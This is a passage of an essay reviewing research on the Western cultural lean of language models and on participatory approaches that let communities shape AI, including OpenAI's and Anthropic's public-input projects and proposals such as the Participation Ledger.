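A T above 1 spreads the answers out, and β keeps the average where it was. Suppose a model gives option 4 on a five-point question a probability of 96% and each other option 1%, for an average of 3.95. Setting T to 2 lowers option 4 to 71% but also lowers the average to 3.64. β then shifts weight back up the scale until the average is 3.95 again, with 77% on option 4 and 12% on option 5. After this correction, the spread of the models' answers was much closer to the spread of people's answers. However, the researchers measured spread as variance, so a good score does not show that a model has matched how a society's answers are divided among the options.

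### Building models in other countries

Developers outside the West could also build their own models. If a model's origin determined its values, Chinese models should answer like Chinese people. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, and ten from American ones. The models answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 and 19 WVS questions about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. The researchers rescaled all ratings to remove differences in rating habits, then compared the pattern of each model's answers with those of Chinese and American respondents.

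All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans was on average .30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people. This gap was only .03 larger for American models than for Chinese ones. This comparison excludes five models that refused to answer some items. On the moral foundations survey, a model's origin made no detectable difference. Chinese prompts and Chinese personas narrowed the gap only slightly.

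The moral foundations result needs careful interpretation because the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. But every model leaned much more strongly toward the Americans, and the WVS data did not have this problem. A few topics accounted for much of the gap on the WVS. Like the Americans, the models rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable.

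The result needs explaining because the Chinese government requires models to reflect socialist values, but Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about the cause. Chinese developers may train their models on a lot of English text, or on the output of American models, as OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing. Training a model to be harmless may also push it towards American answers, because Americans rate care for others more highly than Chinese respondents do.

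A model's origin does matter for some subjects. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and rated how favourable the descriptions were. The ratings differed between models from Arabic countries, China, Russia and the West, and between languages. Perhaps developers and governments pay more attention to how a model describes politicians than to its answers about divorce.

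Local models don't necessarily predict local opinion better, either. Wedgwood and colleagues tested Jais on Arabic, YandexGPT on Russian and Airavata on Hindi, and none beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini at forecasting answers in its own language. Jais's forecasts for Arab countries were worse than its answers to a plain English question. The Jais and Yandex models have only eight billion parameters, so their small size may have hidden any advantage of local knowledge. But building models in more countries will not by itself produce more variety if developers use similar text and methods.

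### The human rights objection

BLOOM, a model trained on text in 46 languages, comes closer to what Atari and colleagues asked for. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, found it the least WEIRD of five models on WVS questions, but they also argue that this involved a trade-off with human rights. They checked the models' answers against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and regional charters from Southeast Asia (ASEAN), the Arab world and Africa, and report that BLOOM and Qwen, the two less WEIRD models, were 2 to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights. BLOOM, for example, agreed that "a man who cannot father children is not a real man".

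The table lists the models from most to least Western. The second column shows how strongly a model's answers favoured Western countries, where 0 means no favouritism. The remaining columns give the percentage of answers that counted as violations.

| Model | Western lean | Universal Declaration | ASEAN | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
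| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

In the headline result, the two less WEIRD models had more violations than GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration. GPT-3.5, the most Western model, did about as badly as Qwen under that declaration and worst of all the models under the ASEAN declaration. GPT-4 stands out, but more Western models did not generally have fewer violations.

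The judging method adds further doubt. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, three of the models being tested, decided by majority vote whether an answer violated a charter. Their verdicts agreed with human ones in 91% of a sample of 150 answers, but a judge that never found a violation would have agreed about 85% of the time, since only 12 to 16% of answers counted as violations. Some answers were counted as violations even though they endorsed nothing. For example, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that authorities "fairly often" prevent opposition candidates from running, and the judges treated this description of elections as an attack on political rights. BLOOM and Qwen also called stealing property somewhat justifiable, which looks more like a poor answer than a non-Western value.

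The objection holds despite these problems because it does not depend on the five models. In the WVS, 91% of New Zealanders said a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan. A counselling chatbot tuned to the Tajik average could do serious harm to a woman whose husband beats her.

The strongest reply is that cultures can differ a great deal without violating anyone's rights. A chatbot can help the woman in Lagos weigh her parents' wishes without violating her rights, though ordering her to obey them might do so. Developers could treat human rights as a minimum and otherwise let the advice vary by culture. That minimum need not be Western, since African, Asian and Latin American states supported the Universal Declaration in 1948, and the African charter gives particular weight to collective rights. Zhou and colleagues suggest writing such principles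 into a model's training, though they expect this to solve only part of the problem. In practice, it is hard to decide what counts as a violation. Their human judges disagreed about whether saying that you would not want drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights.

Describing a culture's values is different from endorsing them. A chatbot that accurately reports how many people in Tajikistan excuse wife-beating is not endorsing that view, and a social worker there might need the figure. Descriptions should be judged by their accuracy, and underestimating Moroccans' moral concern does not protect anyone's rights. Accurately reflecting majority opinion is not enough for advice, because the majority can be wrong and the person asking may not share its views. Wedgwood and colleagues make a similar point about their own scores, saying that a close match with survey answers does not make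 a model morally correct.

A good counsellor in Lagos would understand what the woman's relatives expect, help her judge what she would lose by refusing them, and leave the decision to her. Even this approach is not neutral, because it follows the ethic of autonomy in leaving the decision to the individual.

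## What would it take for communities to shape AI themselves?

Better prompts, retraining and local models all leave a developer in charge. A company could train its counselling chatbot on Nigerian survey answers without letting any Nigerian decide what the chatbot is for. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation gives people real influence over such decisions only if those who hold power give some of it up. Otherwise, it can make decisions the company has already made look legitimate.

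Taking part in the design of technology has sometimes given workers more say over it, but not always. In the 1970s and 1980s, Scandinavian researchers worked with trade unions to find ways to give workers more control over new technology. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the unions feared computers would replace skilled workers or take the skill out of their jobs. The researchers shared what they knew about the machines, which helped the unions bargain over how employers introduced them. Large American companies adopted participatory design in the same decades, but mainly to get better products at lower cost. Office workers helped design the technology they would use, but the companies did not have to give them any power in return.

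Birhane and colleagues also point to British rule in Africa in the 1920s, which worked through local chiefs and customary law. Frederick Lugard, a former governor-general of Nigeria, set out the system in a 1922 book. The chiefs took part in government, but they enforced colonial rules, and their standing made those rules look legitimate. A company could similarly recruit respected Nigerian counsellors to endorse guidelines it had already written.

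### Judging a participatory project

Birhane and colleagues suggest four attributes for judging a project. Reciprocity means participants get a fair return and influence runs in both directions. Reflexivity means the people running the project examine their own aims and respond to criticism. Empowerment is how much participants can shape the project and the terms on which they take part. Duration is how long the involvement lasts, from a single session to a long-term relationship. The paper sets no scores or thresholds, but it lists 17 questions for organisers, such as what participants will own and whether they can withdraw without harm to themselves or their communities.

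Projects also differ in purpose. Some use participation to improve an algorithm or its data. In one case, researchers hired young people with past ties to gangs to interpret tweets that outsiders might misread. Such work can make a system more accurate, but participants often don't learn what the system is for. Other projects use participation, such as focus groups, surveys and co-design, to improve their methods. Participants can then influence a product's features, but not whether it exists. In what Birhane and colleagues call collective exploration, a community starts from its own needs, makes decisions together at every stage and may conclude that it doesn't want a product.

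For the counselling chatbot, these purposes would mean paying Nigerians to rate replies, inviting them to help redesign the service, or asking families in Lagos what help they want before anyone proposes a chatbot. Birhane and colleagues say that the last of these, collective exploration, is rare in AI, where researchers prize speed, efficiency and record scores.

### Three cases, and the right to refuse

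Masakhane, an online community working on African languages, shows how much of a technical project participants can run themselves. More than 400 people from over 20 countries organised work on machine translation for languages that the field had largely ignored. Nobody needed qualifications to join. Participants moved between roles, from supplying language data to building models, and voted on meeting agendas. They produced 46 benchmarks for comparing translation systems, covering translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English. Elmqvist and colleagues cite the project as evidence that participation can work on a large scale.

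The project did well on empowerment, but reciprocity is harder to secure. A company with more computing power could take the shared data, build a commercial translator and become the authority on African languages, while their speakers gained little. This would be co-optation, in which powerful actors use a community's participation for their own ends.

Over ten days in 2018, members of the Māori community in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in te reo Māori, enough to build tools such as speech recognition and spell-checkers. They then kept the recordings from companies, arguing that sharing the data would let outsiders with no connection to the language shape its future. They also drew up protocols based on data sovereignty, a community's right to decide who may use data about it or produced by it, and for what. They insist that Māori people build any technology that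 uses the recordings and benefit directly from it.

Birhane and colleagues count such refusals as a form of participation. The Māori decision settled who could build tools for the language and on what terms, which is more influence than most advisory panels have. If people can't refuse a product, their cooperation is weak evidence that they want it.

However, refusal can conflict with the psychologists' remedy. Atari and colleagues want developers to train on more varied text, but each community that withholds its data leaves general models slightly more dependent on everyone else's.

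The Data Cards Playbook gives participants much less control. Its exercises and templates help teams document a dataset and make it understandable to more people. The exercises encourage reflexivity and can improve the data, but the organisers define the roles and tasks in advance. Participants have no say in how anyone later uses the data, and a well-documented set of photographs could still help train a system that targets refugees. Birhane and colleagues treat the playbook mainly as a way to improve algorithms and data. They also list it as a way to improve methods, so the purposes overlap in practice.

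### The limits of participation

Birhane and colleagues concede that participation cannot replace democratic government. For example, whether counselling chatbots need a licence is a question for lawmakers, who answer to all citizens, including those who never use one. Every invitation to participate also leaves some people out, typically the poorest, those who cannot read well, and those who lack the time or contacts to take part. Calling a group a "community" can also hide inequalities within it. If the company handed power to local elders, the woman in Lagos might have no more say than before.

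The benefits of participation are also hard to measure. New skills, confidence and social ties develop slowly, and Birhane and colleagues suspect that cost-benefit analysis undervalues them. They may be right, but without some measure of success, outsiders will struggle to tell an empowering project from participation-washing. The three cases show what participation can look like, but they do not test whether it produces better systems than ordinary development.

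The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that participation takes time and money and can lead to worse-informed decisions, so it needs a strong justification, such as coercion or pervasive effects on people's lives (summarised in Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024, *Beyond Participatory AI*). He thinks AI adds little of either to what existing institutions already do. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people can no longer opt out of AI, now that it is part of medicine, finance and the courts. Their reply works well for a hospital's diagnostic system, but less well for a counselling app that the woman in Lagos can delete.

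### The participatory ceiling

A general-purpose model such as GPT lacks the definite purpose and identifiable users of a translation project, because its developer intends it for almost any task and other companies adapt it to their own needs. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that this creates a participatory ceiling, a limit on how far affected communities can shape a model meant for everyone.

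Participatory AI scholars have placed existing efforts to involve people in shaping AI on a scale that runs from consultation through inclusion and collaboration to ownership. Rating pairs of a model's replies is consultation, since the developer sets the goals and the raters only choose between options. Drafting rules with the public, or inviting experts to look for a model's weaknesses, can involve real discussion, but the developer still decides what to do with the results. A few projects came close to going beyond this limit, including a proposal for African artists to create and license a shared dataset of their work.

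Suresh and colleagues attribute the limit on community participation partly to company control. Firms answer mainly to shareholders, and working with advocacy groups can expose them to public criticism. But even a charity or a government would find it hard to build a universal model from what communities know, because people know most about their own circumstances and such a model needs general rules. A teacher, for example, can say a great deal about the risks of an AI tutor in her classroom but has less to go on if a developer asks whether a model should value respect above clarity.

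Smaller projects rarely transfer much power either. Elmqvist and colleagues describe a review by Corbett and co-authors that applied Arnstein's ladder of citizen power to recent research on participatory AI. Most of the work only informed or consulted people, which puts it on the lower rungs. Elmqvist and colleagues think no community process can realistically overcome the cost and scale of training the largest models, some of which cost more than a billion dollars. They focus on systems that people build on top of these models.

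Suresh and colleagues propose a similar solution with three layers. The foundation is the general model. The "subfloor" above it consists of resources for a whole field, such as shared data, adapted models and audits. Non-profits, unions or local governments would own these resources. The surface is a specific use in a specific place. In one hypothetical example, hospitals want AI to write up doctors' conversations with patients. Patient groups pool recordings of dialects and accents that might otherwise cause errors, and they list the risks that audits should cover. People at each hospital then decide whether they want the tool.

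For the counselling chatbot, an association of Nigerian counsellors could maintain the guidelines and tests, and a clinic in Lagos could decide with its clients whether to offer the service. Suresh and colleagues thus favour community control over a field's resources and over each use, with broader input into the shared general model. But an adapted model inherits the general model's faults. If the general model misrepresents Nigerian families, the counsellors may struggle to correct it. Training on small local datasets can also flatten cultural differences, as the experiments with survey answers showed.

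### When AI companies ask the public

Some companies have invited the public to help set the rules for a general model. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), an Anthropic project, a representative sample of about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles. The researchers trained one model on this public "constitution" and another on the company's own. The public version showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes and did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, which suggests public input need not make a model less capable.

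However, the researchers kept only the principles that most people agreed on. According to Suresh and colleagues, this excluded the question of whether a model should put individual or collective good first, which is what the woman in Lagos and her relatives disagree about. Peter and Devlin (2025) add in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models.

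OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed a more international group of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English. Each ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

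This is only weak evidence that the public supports the rules. Participants reviewed replies, not the rules themselves. The model that applied the rules was also trained on human preference data, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants' rankings regardless of the rules.

The exercise led to modest changes. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary on a software vendor's website, gives the wording of one, which clarified that OpenAI's models may write political content for a broad audience regardless of the politician, party or campaign. Many participants also wanted more tailored political content, and erotica for consenting adults. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI rejected tailored political content because of the risk of large-scale targeting, and postponed a decision on erotica. Even an accepted change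 may take time to affect the chatbot, since training can lag behind the written rules.

OpenAI kept the final say and did not check its proposed changes with the participants. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can suggest changes and that people from many departments approve them. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes frontier systems as reflecting the views of "a handful of employees". OpenAI counts dozens of contributors to the text, but the process is still internal.

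OpenAI argues that no single institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone, and that public input can improve the defaults most people use. Publishing the rules also helps outsiders tell a deliberate choice from a mistake. The company also argues that its reviewers must consider risks that participants cannot see when they judge one reply at a time. One person may reasonably want a campaign letter tailored to her neighbours, but millions of such letters could manipulate an election. This is a good reason for someone to review the public's choices, but it does not show that the reviewer should be OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the outcome.

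Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) followed up with *CoVal*, which published about 15,000 criteria for judging replies, many of them written by participants. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some criteria ruled out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another called for relevant Islamic context. A condensed version of the dataset keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. For this prompt, it kept a mention of gender equality and dropped the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the condensed version often reflects the dominant views among participants, so a varied group can still produce a narrow default.

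OpenAI says that future work could define several defaults, each reflecting a different set of values. This would broaden public input, but the company would still own the models. Surveying more people would not change that. Anthropic (2026) has surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI, but answering the survey did not give them a vote on the company's models.

### Making participation binding

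Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that participation needs legal force. They want representatives of the people affected to have real decision-making power, including the power to refuse a system before anyone develops it. They suggest new regulation and outside audits, and favour exploring alternatives to company ownership.

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a more technical tool, the Participation Ledger, a digital record that links people's contributions to changes in a system. Suppose residents notice that an AI tool for urban planning draws public squares without continuous paths for wheelchairs. The ledger records their complaint, what they have consented to and how the organisers will pay them. The developers log their correction and attach a test, made up of prompts and a scoring guide, which they rerun on later versions. If an update fails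 the test, an authorised community representative can use a "capability voucher" to pause that function until the developers fix it. Contributors can also earn credits when their tests catch new faults, which an organisation can convert into payment.

Participatory projects seldom keep such records. Mushkani examined public documents from four urban AI projects and found that only one specified how it paid participants. None fully documented which contributions led to which changes.

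The ledger would bind only organisations that adopted it through their own policies or contracts. A clinic in Lagos could let a patients' group pause its chatbot, but neither the clinic nor the group could force the company behind the general model to change that model. Mushkani acknowledges that the ledger is not a legal instrument and reports no long-term use in a public service. An organisation might also fill in the records diligently without giving up any power. Under the proposal, communities would have enforceable input into shared systems but would not need to own them.

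Peter and Devlin go further towards community ownership. They argue that companies gain influence over what people know by deciding which views a model repeats and which it suppresses. They therefore want to decentralise alignment, the training that steers a model's behaviour and values. They use two fictional examples to show that how far to decentralise depends on how the model is used.

The first is a video game with characters from real communities, which games often stereotype. A community could train a small add-on that changes how a shared model portrays its members. The technique, called low-rank adaptation, needs much less computing power than retraining the whole model. The community could license the add-on to game studios and withdraw the licence if it objected to a storyline. It would not need any other community's agreement, and a subgroup that disliked the add-on could train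 its own.

Peter and Devlin support community ownership for some uses of AI and broader input into a shared model for others. For a chatbot that advises voters, they favour a shared system under public oversight, in which political parties, citizens and independent monitors all take part. If every party ran its own chatbot, voters might hear only the views they already held.

The counselling chatbot partly resembles both examples. Families in Lagos and Oslo don't have to agree on what good advice is, which favours local control. But the woman's interests may differ from her community's, so local control could harm her without minimum protection of her rights. A church, a women's group and a council of elders might train three quite different chatbots, and she would need to be free to choose among them.

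Local ownership may not change a model's values much, either. An add-on may fail to remove the biases of the model beneath it, and even models built by Chinese companies tend toward American values. Many communities also lack the money, time or technical skill to train an add-on. Peter and Devlin suggest that universities could develop easier tools, or that public funds could pay for them.
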